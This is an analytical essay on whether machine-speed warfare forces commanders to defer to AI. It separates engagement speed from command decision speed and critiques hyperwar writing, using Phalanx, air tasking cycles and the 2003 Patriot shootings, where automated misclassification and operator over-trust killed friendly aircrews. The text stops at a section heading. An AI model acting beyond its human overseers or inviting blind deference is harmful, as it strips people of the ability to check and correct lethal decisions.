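# Engagement speed and command decision speed in arguments about machine-speed warfare

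## Two speeds, and the argument that runs them together

Machine-speed warfare loosely means fighting in which sensors, software and weapons act faster than a person can follow. Many who write about it conclude that commanders will have to hand their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). But soldiers use the word "decision" for very different things, as a comparison of a warship's gun with a headquarters on land shows.

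Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry as their last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at an incoming missile, then assesses whether the shots destroyed it. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting. In automatic mode, nobody on board picks the target or presses a trigger, though somebody chose earlier to switch that mode on.

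A commander running an air campaign may consider extending the strikes to supply depots across a neighbouring country's border. The headquarters staff then have to work out whether they have the aircraft and munitions to sustain the strikes, whether the neighbour will enter the war, what the allies will tolerate, and whether their own government wants a wider war. Work like this usually takes hours to weeks. A faster gun on a ship doesn't help the staff answer any of these questions, and doesn't obviously make any of them more urgent.

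### The levels of war and the kinds of time

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, forces fight engagements and battles. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns, which link many battles to one aim. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior officers choose the aims of the war and decide whether to fight, escalate or stop. Phalanx works at the tactical level. The decision about the depots is operational, and it is also strategic if the neighbour might join in.

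Engagement speed is how quickly a weapon takes effect on a target once a force has detected it. Command decision speed is how quickly a commander or government goes from recognising a problem to issuing an order that directs forces. A navy can double its engagement speed by buying a better radar without changing its command decision speed.

To determine whether anyone is short of time, you need to compare three durations, since neither speed is enough to settle it. *Time available* is how long a decision can wait before the option disappears or the harm happens. *Time used* is how long the organisation actually takes, which can be shorter or longer than the time available. A staff may spend three days on a decision that could have waited three weeks, or on one that was needed within hours. *Review time* is the least time a person needs to examine a recommendation well enough to have a reason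 for rejecting it, which is longer than the time needed to press "no".

Recommendations in this setting come mostly from decision-support systems, software that gives commanders information, targets or plans but does not fire weapons. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the United States is using such systems in its war against Iran to get targeting information to commanders faster. A commander shows *deference* when she acts on an AI system's recommendation without judging it independently, so a commander who reads a machine-made summary and then argues with it is not deferring. Deference is *forced* only when the time available is shorter than the review time and nobody can change either.

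People under pressure may also defer to a machine when they don't strictly have to. Psychologists call this automation bias, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, defines as relying too much on automated suggestions and disregarding contrary information. It lists time pressure among the things that make the bias worse. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, agrees, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both works appear to rely on a single 2004 paper by Mary Cummings. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes the behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. It also reports an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public took advice from an algorithm or a human analyst while identifying targets. The cadets' training seemed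 to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, though the experiment could not prove it. Hurry therefore probably does make people more likely to defer, but this evidence does not establish how much it affects commanders of campaigns.

### Boyd's loop

The belief that quick decisions win wars owes a great deal to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975. As an instructor in Nevada, he had a standing forty-dollar bet that he could start with another pilot on his tail and outmanoeuvre him for a kill in under forty seconds. His editor reports that he never lost the bet.

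Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A pilot sees the other aircraft bank (observe), works out what it is turning into (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide), flies it (act) and looks again. If he completes the cycle faster than his opponent, the opponent is always responding to a position the pilot has already left. Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, meaning the experience, culture and training through which a person makes sense of what he sees, and that orientation shapes all the other steps. In Johnson's view, popular versions of the loop miss this because they treat it as a measure of speed.

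The OODA loop began as an account of air combat and was later applied to whole armies. Boyd turned it into briefings on the history of war, spent years teaching manoeuvre warfare to young Marine officers, and talked often with the Army generals who were developing a new doctrine for combined land and air operations. Price (2023) describes the loop as the idea underlying Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services. Johnson reports that critics find the loop of little use beyond air combat, for example in nuclear brinkmanship or an insurgency, and that defenders reply that Boyd only ever meant it as an analogy.

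*A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of briefings from 1987, gives every level "from simple to complex (platoon to theater)" its own OODA cycle. The cycle gets longer at higher levels because commanders there have more events to take in. Boyd wanted the fast tempo below to work inside "the slower rhythm but larger pattern" above, so that the force would hold together, and he did not regard the slower cycle as a defect to remove. He therefore recommended what soldiers now call mission command, which gives junior commanders wide freedom within an agreed aim, and took the German army as his model. He thought of a mission as a contract in which the subordinate serves the superior's intent and the superior leaves the method to the subordinate.

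Boyd valued speed in operational leadership as well as in tactics. He quoted a German general, Günther Blumentritt, who said of both that every minute gained on the enemy is an advantage. But citing Boyd for the view that a theatre commander must keep pace with the fastest weapon in the theatre reverses his view.

The loop also gave people terms for a human's role in relation to a machine. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can step in before the machine's action takes effect. Writers use these terms differently, and "on the loop" assumes that the person has enough time to step in. If a supervisor needs fifteen seconds to notice that a radar track is an airliner, and the system fires after five, she is out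 of the loop for that engagement even if the organisation chart puts her on it.

### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the case for handing command to AI looks like this:

1. Engagements now run at machine speed.
2. People cannot decide at that speed.
3. The side that decides faster wins.
4. So commanders must defer to AI.

Writers rarely set out all four lines together, and the meaning of "decision" tends to broaden from one line to the next. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) about hyperwar, their term for conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop and responses become nearly instantaneous. That sounds like Phalanx. But when Husain later restated the idea in the journal *PRISM*, he wrote that hyperwar would end up "minimizing human control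 over most decisions", and he included competition as well as conflict. This is a broader claim, because most decisions in a war are not about shooting down missiles.

The third line appears almost word for word in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, a think-tank briefing which says that whoever uses technology to reach the best decisions first wins. The next sentence is about where humans fit among "decisions made in seconds, and battles waged in minutes", and leaves out campaigns and governments. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes a 2016 statement, which it credits to China's defence ministry, that moves from the speed of combat to most decision-making in a single sentence. It says the tempo of combat will rise until the human brain can't cope with the battlefield and "must relinquish most decision-making to highly intelligent machines". The statement then returns to engagements,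 with humans on the loop watching over "machine-driven engagements".

Critics of the race for speed can also conflate engagement speed with command decision speed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* objects that armies seeking speed are reducing Boyd's loop to a one-way line from prediction to action, and so losing the feedback that lets a force correct itself. This is a serious concern, but the article also attributes the change to "threats that move faster than human judgment", without distinguishing a gunner's judgment from a general's.

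Try reading "decide" in one sense all the way through. Suppose it means firing. Then the argument does fairly well, and it concludes that where missiles arrive in seconds, the people who would otherwise aim and shoot must let a machine do it. The US Navy accepted that long ago. It first installed Phalanx in 1980, on the USS *Coral Sea*, and no one inferred that admirals should defer to it. (An advocate of the argument can fairly answer that Phalanx is one gun on one ship, while AI now speeds up work across a whole force. That is a point about how much fast fighting there is, and it comes back below.)

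If "decide" instead means commanding, the second line means that people cannot direct a campaign in the seconds it takes to stop a missile. That is true, but it matters only if the campaign needs to be directed at that speed.

The argument as people usually make it takes firing from one reading and commanding from the other. In the second line "decide" means to fire; by the conclusion it means to command. Philosophers call this equivocation, and it makes the argument invalid: the three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. The durations defined above show where the hole is. Forced deference requires

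time available < review time

for the very decision that the commander is supposed to hand over. The missile supplies a case where this holds for an engagement. It gives no value at all for the time available on the depots.

The third line also shifts meaning, and even in one sense it is a tendency with many exceptions. Boyd, who believed in tempo as much as anyone, listed Germany's Ardennes offensive of 1944–45 among the unsuccessful uses of blitzkrieg. The think-tank version includes the word "best", which matters because a side that reaches a bad decision first has gained very little. Even if the line were true without exception at every level, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a commander can get faster by means other than deference, for instance by asking the staff for two options instead of five, or by letting subordinates settle more for themselves.

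### What would make it valid

The argument is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true, and it can be repaired. It needs a further premise that speed in the engagement puts pressure on command, and there are two ways to supply that premise.

One way to support the conclusion is to show that the higher decision has the same deadline as the engagement, so that the general or the president also has only seconds or minutes before the option disappears or the harm happens. People who make this case usually point to warning of a nuclear attack, or to a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. If they are right about a particular case, the commander has less time available than she needs for review, and the word "must" in the conclusion is justified for that case. But they have to show this for the decision in question, because the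 speed of the shooting does not establish it.

The other is to show that fast engagements use up the higher commander's time, even though her own decision could wait. Suppose the commander with the depots has until tonight to decide, works a twelve-hour day, and needs three hours to examine the recommendation properly. On a quiet day she has time to spare. But if her forces start finding targets faster, and she must personally approve each strike at ten minutes apiece, sixty strikes take ten hours. That leaves her only two hours to examine the recommendation, even though the deadline for the depots hasn't changed.

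This second route is easy to overlook because each decision in it looks unhurried on its own. It also involves a choice that the slogan about machine speed leaves out. The commander is short of time because somebody arranged for all sixty approvals to come to her. Boyd would have delegated them to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes something similar for forces that include AI, with people giving up direct control of execution, where their involvement cancels the advantage of speed, but still setting the mission. Delegating the sixty strikes to junior officers or to machines would leave the commander the decision about the depots, but whether either is wise is a hard question, and the answer may differ between the two.

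The levels describe kinds of decision, which don't always match the rank of the person deciding. A president who approves a strike on one vehicle is making a tactical decision. So is a lieutenant on a border who has four seconds to decide whether to fire on a foreign patrol, though her decision may start a war. General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps coined the phrase "strategic corporal" in the 1990s for junior leaders whose choices can have such consequences. Johnson pairs it with the opposite case, the "tactical general" who intervenes in small fights.

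Johnson concludes from this that keeping AI at the tactical level will do little to contain its consequences, because tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". "Invariably" seems too strong, since most shots that Phalanx might fire would not change the aims of a war. But his objection does apply to anyone who thinks the modest version of the argument, which hands over only the firing, is therefore harmless. A machine that fires on the wrong patrol can have the same strategic effects as a lieutenant who does. It doesn't follow that the government must decide as fast as the lieutenant. Her shot may confront ministers with a new strategic decision, but how long they can take over it depends on what the neighbour does next.

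## Establish which decision a speed claim is about

Comparing the time available with the review time only makes sense once you know which decision both figures describe. Claims about the speed of war often leave this out. Four questions usually recover it, provided you write the answers down:

1. Who decides?
2. What does that person decide?
3. By when?
4. Who or what sets the deadline?

Suppose somebody claims that drones now fly too fast for a regional air-defence commander to wait for her staff. The claim could be about whether to shoot at drones already in the air, or about whether to move a missile battery from one city to another before the next raid. If the drones are ten minutes away, the shooting has to start within ten minutes, and faster drones would shorten that time. Moving the battery takes a day of driving, so if the enemy raids every third night, she has about two days to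 decide, regardless of how fast the drones fly.

The question of who sets the deadline is easy to overlook and often matters most. A defender can't change the flight time of an incoming missile, but a headquarters can move its own seven o'clock briefing, so such a deadline can't force deference.

Once you have written down the answers, you can sort the claim. The writer *stays with engagements* if the conclusion is still about whoever, or whatever, does the shooting. The writer *slides* if they start with shooting and end with commanding without explaining the move. The writer *argues for a link* if they do explain it, for example by saying that the enemy's next advance will close off the commander's options by nightfall. A writer can slide to a true conclusion or argue for a false link, so the sorting only shows what they still have to prove.

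### Hyperwar

Allen and Husain have explained hyperwar several times, and the decisions they assign to machines vary. Husain was fairly restrained in an interview with C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He spoke of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness", so that people could hardly stay in the loop "in most places". But he expected commanders to keep supplying intent, and he said people would still choose whether to start hostilities. He thought even pulling the trigger might need a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He expected machines to take over "the prosecution of much of the war", which lies between the choice to fight and the trigger.

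Husain and Allen predict that human decision-making will shrink to a minimum in the "vast majority of processes" that war requires. People will give broad inputs, and machines will plan, execute and adapt. They list planning by name, and planning a campaign is operational work. The phrase "vast majority" alone wouldn't show that the prediction reaches that level. A force in heavy fighting makes thousands of small choices for every decision about the campaign, so machines could make 99 in 100 decisions without making any of a general's. Husain and Allen give no deadline for planning. They say that automating decisions produces the speed, which doesn't explain why a plan would have to be ready sooner.

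Their 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute comes closer to arguing for a link between engagement speed and command speed. They write that the speed of hyperwar comes "in almost equal parts" from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports decisions in command and control. On this account, a faster headquarters is part of what hyperwar means, which is a reason to think command *can* speed up. To show that it *must*, they would have to point to an opponent whose own headquarters has become faster and whose orders now leave the other side less time.

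Allen and Husain (2021) describe that opponent in *AI Will Change War*. According to the summary of their talk, a United States that adopts these systems late will decide and adapt more slowly than its enemy and be easier to surprise strategically. This is the best version of the hyperwar argument, because they explain how pressure could reach a commander who isn't shooting at anything. The amount of pressure depends on figures they don't give. If an enemy staff that took three days to plan an operation now takes one, the staff facing it may have one day instead of three. That would hurt, but a day is still a long time to examine a recommendation. The summary describes the OODA loop falling to "near zero", which is hard to picture for a staff deciding whether to widen a war, though easy to picture for a gun.

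### The battlefield singularity

Writers on hyperwar often mention a Chinese counterpart, the battlefield singularity, which Elsa Kania described in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's summary of the report (CNAS, 2017), "certain PLA thinkers" (the PLA is China's military) anticipate a point at which human cognition can't keep pace with the speed of decision-making and the tempo of combat.

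In its text, *The Singularity Warfare* credits China's defence ministry with the longer passage quoted earlier, in which the human brain gives up most decision-making to machines. The footnote, however, names Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who published the passage on the website China Military Online in March 2016. The passage therefore appears to be one academic's forecast, and the footnote does not support citing it as the ministry's position.

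Chen answers the four questions only vaguely. He names "the human brain" as the decision-maker, and his claim covers most decisions. He gives no deadline, saying only that the battlefield changes too quickly. Because he doesn't specify a rank, the claim shifts from a gunner's decisions to a general's.

Kania is more careful. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare*, she says that keeping humans in the loop could become a liability for using weapons "or even certain aspects of decision-making". The words "or even" extend the claim beyond firing weapons, and "certain aspects" limits how far it extends. Retellings tend to drop both qualifiers. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), for example, describes the Chinese idea as combat whose pace "eclipses human decision-making". Kania's report also notes that the PLA is interested in AI for command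 decisions. That is evidence that Chinese officers want such tools at headquarters, but it doesn't show that fast combat would force them to follow the tools' recommendations.

### Bad decisions, made faster

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who did much to bring AI into the American military, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster. People often repeat his question in this debate. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, relayed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

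Terminators are robot soldiers, so the decisions in question are presumably about whom to shoot. Read that way, the worry is sound, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a robot hits with 60 per cent of its shots and a human gunner with 90 per cent, but the robot always fires first and a hit ends the duel. With one shot each, the robot wins 60 per cent of the time. The gunner wins only if the robot misses and she then hits:

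0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

She wins 36 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 4 per cent both miss. The worse shot usually wins because when it hits, she doesn't get a turn.

Few campaign decisions work like this. If an enemy staff settles on a poor plan on Monday, the other side can usually still choose a good one on Wednesday, and may gain from having watched the poor one begin. Sometimes the enemy's plan does remove that choice, for instance by seizing the only bridge. Work's question then applies to command as well, but somebody has to show that the earlier decision would remove the later choice.

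Work's other remarks suggest that he distinguished engagement speed from command decision speed. He asked "at what point is the human an impediment?" in an article that survives in a repost, Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019). The surrounding passage is about missiles flying a mile per second, self-directed drone swarms and computers attacking one another. He talked differently about commanders. Breaking Defense (2017) reported his view that learning machines would give more of them *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for a great commander's intuitive grasp of a battle. In a speech covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, he said that the Pentagon wanted to enhance and accelerate human control of its forces, not replace it. His remark about bad but faster decisions is about engagements, and anyone who uses it to argue for deferring to machines at headquarters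 is extending it beyond what he said.

### The coach on the sideline

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre begins his forecast with the automatic air defences that warships have carried since the 1980s. He calls this a very narrow domain of machine control and imagines it growing until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along a whole front. He says the shift "might take several decades". He was more doubtful in an earlier passage, quoted in *The Singularity Warfare*, where he put such large-scale swarming "decades away, if at all".

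In Scharre's forecast, people are like a coach on the sideline, who can change the general guidance but can't step in during play. The coach still chooses the formation and the substitutes, and faster play doesn't mean he must choose them in a second. This part of the forecast therefore leaves command with people.

Scharre expects machines to take over some command because they can manage more units at once, a reason that has little to do with deadlines. No general could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide into companies, platoons and squads. Scharre attributes this hierarchy to the limits of human cognition, and he asks the listener to imagine football with 100 players a side and 50 balls. A swarm could coordinate itself without the layers in between. If he is right, machines might do much of what captains and lieutenants do now. This is a serious argument about small-unit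 command, and it would hold even in a slow war. He wants people to keep control of escalation, partly because he fears a flash war, which could put human commanders under a deadline too.

### Claims with limits

Some writers say which decisions their claim covers. The American Security Project briefing emphasizes winning by deciding first, but it predicts that "strategic decisions will remain the domain of humans" while machines make the tactical ones. It also expects automation to leave commanders more capacity for strategy, the opposite of what is usually argued. But the briefing doesn't address the operational level, so the commander considering strikes on depots across a border couldn't tell from it whether machines will make her decision.

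An opinion piece of 2026 in The Cipher Brief is more exact. Its subject is "a specific class of decisions", in places where attackers have become much faster than defenders, and it leaves planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel to people. The main example is a software flaw. An AI system finds the flaw in a network and proposes a repair, which then waits for a person to approve it while an attacker's AI may already be building a way in. All four questions have answers here. A network defender decides whether to install the repair, she has until the attacker strikes, and the attacker sets that deadline. (The piece also gives figures for how quickly attackers now exploit new flaws.)

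One could still dispute the conclusion, since a hasty repair can break the network it was supposed to protect, but the claim is specific enough to argue with. The piece is less specific about missiles and bombs. The author doesn't recommend rushing to full autonomy there, and asks whether the people nominally in the loop are doing anything.

### The chess clock

William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, draw their evidence from centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team and the person has the last word. They report that when a centaur player has between thirty and sixty seconds for a move, the "human does not add any value". They infer that armies will drift towards "minotaur warfare", in which the machine directs and people carry out its instructions. They think this may be appropriate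 at the tactical and operational levels, but they want people in charge at the strategic level.

The quality of the chess evidence is hard to judge. The article credits Scharre with the idea of centaur warfighting and the analogy to chess, but it quotes the sentence about thirty to sixty seconds without attributing it to him or anyone else, and it gives no tournament, date or strength of player. The figure may come from measurements over hundreds of games or from an experienced player's opinion. Until somebody identifies the original source, it is safer to treat the figure as an anecdote.

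Suppose it is correct all the same. A player chooses the next move, has up to a minute, and plays against a clock that the organisers set. Review time is longer than the time available, so the player has to defer to the computer or play worse. The same could well be true of a gunner facing twenty missiles at once. But the article gives no reason to think that an operational commander has a minute per decision, and without one the claim slides. If anything, the chess figure favours keeping people in operational command, since it implies that a person with more than a minute does add something, and such commanders usually have hours. (Perhaps chess programs have become so strong that a person adds nothing even with a whole afternoon to think. That would be an argument about skill, and it would need evidence that AI plans campaigns as well as it plays chess.)

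Barry and his colleagues do argue for a link at the strategic level. They cite Marc Bloch, the historian who served on a French army staff in 1940 and blamed the defeat on the leadership's slow, rigid thinking, and they ask what would happen to such leaders against adversaries acting "at electronic speed". Bloch's account is good evidence that slow command can lose a war. But French commanders had days to respond, and used them badly, as German armour took about a week to get from the Meuse to the Channel. Their failure is an argument for faster staffs and more flexible generals, but it is weak evidence about a commander who has only seconds.

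### How fast the Pentagon adopts new models

"Speed" can also mean how quickly a military gets new software into use. In two important US policy documents on military AI from 2026, the word mostly refers to this adoption speed. A reader could mistake the phrase "speed wins" in one of them for an official endorsement of the claim that the side that decides faster wins.

The phrase is a heading in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the new name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth writes there that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and tells the department to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He also directs its Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth chose that deadline and could change it to 60 days at any time. Kane and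 Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department has already missed another of its own deadlines, having promised first demonstrations of its priority projects by July.

A few passages in the strategy are easier to misread. One project is supposed to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". It covers the development of new military capabilities from technical intelligence, though the phrase sounds like a claim about targeting. Hegseth also wants "operational cycle-time metrics" for each project, which might measure how fast a unit fights or how fast a project team improves its product. The second seems more likely, because the metrics go into monthly progress reports next to deployment velocity, but the wording allows either.

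Only one project, Agent Network, bears directly on command. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers both command and engagement decisions. Hegseth clearly wants AI in headquarters as well as in weapons, but he doesn't say that planners are running out of time or that they should accept what the agents propose.

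President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, and its references to speed are again mostly about adopting AI. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to "rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". The memorandum mentions "time-sensitive" missions, its closest reference to the pace of fighting, but doesn't specify which missions or how much time they allow. It orders an update within 90 days to the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, so that the adoption of AI respects the chain of command. It also holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties at every level. The public text doesn't transfer any command decision to a machine, though the memorandum also has a classified annex.

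Specialists have mostly read the two documents correctly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a move from putting cautious governance first to "speed of adoption first", and Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reads the January strategy as a mandate for "wartime speeds of AI adoption". Kane and Chaudhry make one error when they write that the June memorandum also requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. That rule is in the January strategy. The only 30-day limit in the memorandum concerns waivers for contractors, which agency heads must report to two presidential assistants.

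Adoption speed can still affect command, though hardly in the way the slogan suggests. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if the department rushes testing to meet a 30-day deadline, operators will receive models whose failures nobody has identified, and will learn to distrust and bypass them. Frequent model changes probably also affect review time. An officer who has worked with one model for a year knows roughly where it goes wrong and can check those places first. If she gets a new model every few months, she has to check more of each recommendation or trust it blindly. Fast adoption could therefore bring her closer to forced deference even if the enemy does nothing.

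The table sets out the claims by the decision each one concerns.

| Claim | Decision | Deadline, and what sets it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperwar, in Husain and Allen | Most processes of war, including planning | None given | Slides |
| Hyperwar, in Allen and Husain | Decisions in a conflict generally | "Near zero"; a faster enemy | Argues for a link, but without figures for command |
| Chen's singularity, in *The Singularity Warfare* | "Most decision-making", at no stated rank | None given; the tempo of combat | Slides |
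| Work's remark, in 80,000 Hours | Presumably whom a robot shoots | The enemy's first shot | Stays with engagements |
| Scharre's forecast, in 80,000 Hours | How swarms fight and coordinate along a front | Faster than people can react; the enemy's swarms | Mostly stays with engagements; argues for links through coordination and escalation |
| American Security Project | Tactical decisions | Seconds to minutes; the pace of battle | Stays with engagements; silent on the operational level |
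| The Cipher Brief on cyber defence | Whether to install a repair | Before the flaw is exploited; the attacker | Stays with engagements |
| Chess, in Modern War Institute | Tactical and operational command | 30 to 60 seconds; a chess clock | Slides |
| France in 1940, in Modern War Institute | Strategic leadership | Days; the German advance | Argues for a link, and supports faster command |
| January strategy, Department of War | When to field a new model | 30 days; the Secretary | Concerns adoption |
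| June memorandum, White House | How agencies buy, field and govern AI | Mostly 90 or 120 days; the President | Concerns adoption |

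## Measure the time at each level of command

Once you know which decision a claim is about, you can time that decision. Most published figures show how much time a force uses to make a decision, because armed forces record their own schedules but can only guess at the enemy's.

You usually have to work out the time available yourself. Carrying out an order takes time too, which leaves less for deciding:

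time available = time until the option is lost − time needed to carry out the order

If enemy tanks will reach a bridge in ten hours and engineers need four hours to demolish it, the commander has six hours to decide.

### A missile over the horizon

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until late. The distance at which the radar can first detect one depends on the height of both:

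d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile. (The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards.) For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres:

4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 27.6 km

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers those 28 or so kilometres in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second it takes about 28 seconds. Both figures are times until impact, so there is less time than that to decide.

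How much shorter depends on the defence. Suppose a ship takes six seconds from detecting a missile to launching an interceptor, and the interceptor averages 800 metres a second. It meets the faster missile after another 12 seconds, nearly 10 kilometres away, so the ship's engagement speed is 18 seconds. If an officer adds 15 seconds by checking the radar track before she allows the launch, the interceptor meets the missile only 3 kilometres from the ship, too late for a second try if the first interceptor misses. If she takes 25 seconds, the missile hits the ship before she has finished. With a 15-second check, the interceptor would still meet the slower missile more than 15 kilometres from the ship.

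So even here, whether the officer must defer depends on which missile is coming and on the radar. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres gains less than eight seconds against the faster missile. But an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 235 kilometres away, nearly four minutes before impact, provided its radar can pick the missile out from the waves and the data reaches the ship. If a navy keeps such aircraft in the air, its officers may not have to defer.

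### Who turns on the automatic mode

Where a navy can't get more warning, it can let the ship fire by itself and have people decide earlier. Phalanx works like this, and so does Aegis, the system that links the radars and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. The crew enter rules beforehand about which tracks to engage, for example by speed, height and direction. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, decides when the ship may fire under those rules without further approval. They seldom have to make that decision in seconds, because a captain usually knows hours ahead that the ship will come within range of hostile missiles. The captain can also turn the automatic mode off when friendly aircraft are due.

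Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile, also has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew set the mode but follow firing rules from higher command. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019), an area air defence commander draws up the defence plan, and the air headquarters' daily orders come with instructions on identifying and engaging aircraft. The people who write those instructions usually work on a cycle of about three days, so the rules for an engagement lasting seconds can come from a much slower process.

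### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew of the first battery had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. If the figure is right, it is the time available only if the dot was a missile. A Tornado flying home imposed no deadline, so the crew had a mistaken one because the computer had misclassified the aircraft.

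The British board of inquiry found several causes. The Register (2004), citing the defence minister's statement, reported that the Tornado's identification system, which should have answered Patriot's coded query, had failed, and that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) were too wide. A later article in The Register (2004) added that the American crew were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The crew could also see only a limited picture. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who doubts an icon needs another source of information, and without one an extra minute may not help her much.

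A summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, covers both shootings and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board found that identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

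The board credited Patriot with eight successes and one probable success against the nine missiles. It recommended more operator control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training, but it didn't conclude that people should take over the shooting of ballistic missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He said the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British, and that Patriot needed much more restrictive rules if it couldn't tell a plane from a missile. Commanders could have tightened those rules before the first shooting, when they had far more than 60 seconds to act.

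### Three days to write an air tasking order

At the operational level, the easiest duration to find is that of the joint air tasking cycle, by which a US headquarters turns a commander's aims into missions for aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six stages:

1. Objectives, effects and guidance. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, consults the subordinate commanders and decides how much of the air effort goes to each purpose.
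2. Target development. A team screens and ranks the targets that various units have nominated, and the commander or a representative approves the list.
3. Weaponeering and allocation. Planners choose weapons and aimpoints, consider the likely harm to civilians, and match targets to aircraft. The services normally say at least 36 hours before the order takes effect which aircraft they can lend.
4. Production and dissemination. The staff write the air tasking order, which usually covers 24 hours of flying, and send it to the units.
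5. Execution planning and force execution. Crews plan and fly the missions, and the headquarters redirects aircraft when new targets appear.
6. Assessment. Analysts work out what the strikes achieved, which can take days or weeks.

The Joint Chiefs call 72 hours "fairly standard" for the time from the first guidance to the start of flying. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives 72 to 96 hours for developing an order. A headquarters still issues a new order every day because it usually has five in progress at once, with one being assessed, one being carried out, and three at different stages of preparation.

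All of this is time used. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) attributes the length of the cycle to time and distance: ground crews have to prepare aircraft, and aircrews have to plan their missions and fly in from distant airfields. That explanation does not include how long an enemy will wait. Some airmen think the cycle is longer than it needs to be. At a 2016 conference, Major General Thomas Deale, then director of operations at Air Combat Command, called the 72-hour schedule of the 1991 Gulf War "archaic", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted aircrews to take off with only a general idea of where to go and receive their targets late in the flight.

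Air Force aircraft can hit a target within minutes of the information arriving, and the service calls it a misperception that a target needs 72 to 96 hours' notice. It calls these faster strikes *dynamic targeting*, as opposed to *deliberate targeting*, which goes through the full cycle. Anyone who compares a three-day order with a drone that strikes in minutes is therefore comparing a whole air force's plan for a day with a single attack.

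Suppose lorries will empty the depots across the border in 40 hours, and the commander's aircraft need four hours to arm and get there. She has 36 hours to decide. An order started from scratch would come too late, but her staff could add the depots to an order already in preparation or redirect aircraft on the day. Neither option requires her to accept a machine's recommendation without reading it. The border may cause more delay than the planning, because a target can count as *sensitive* if striking it would have political consequences, and the military has to raise sensitive targets with the national leadership.

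### How an army divides its planning time

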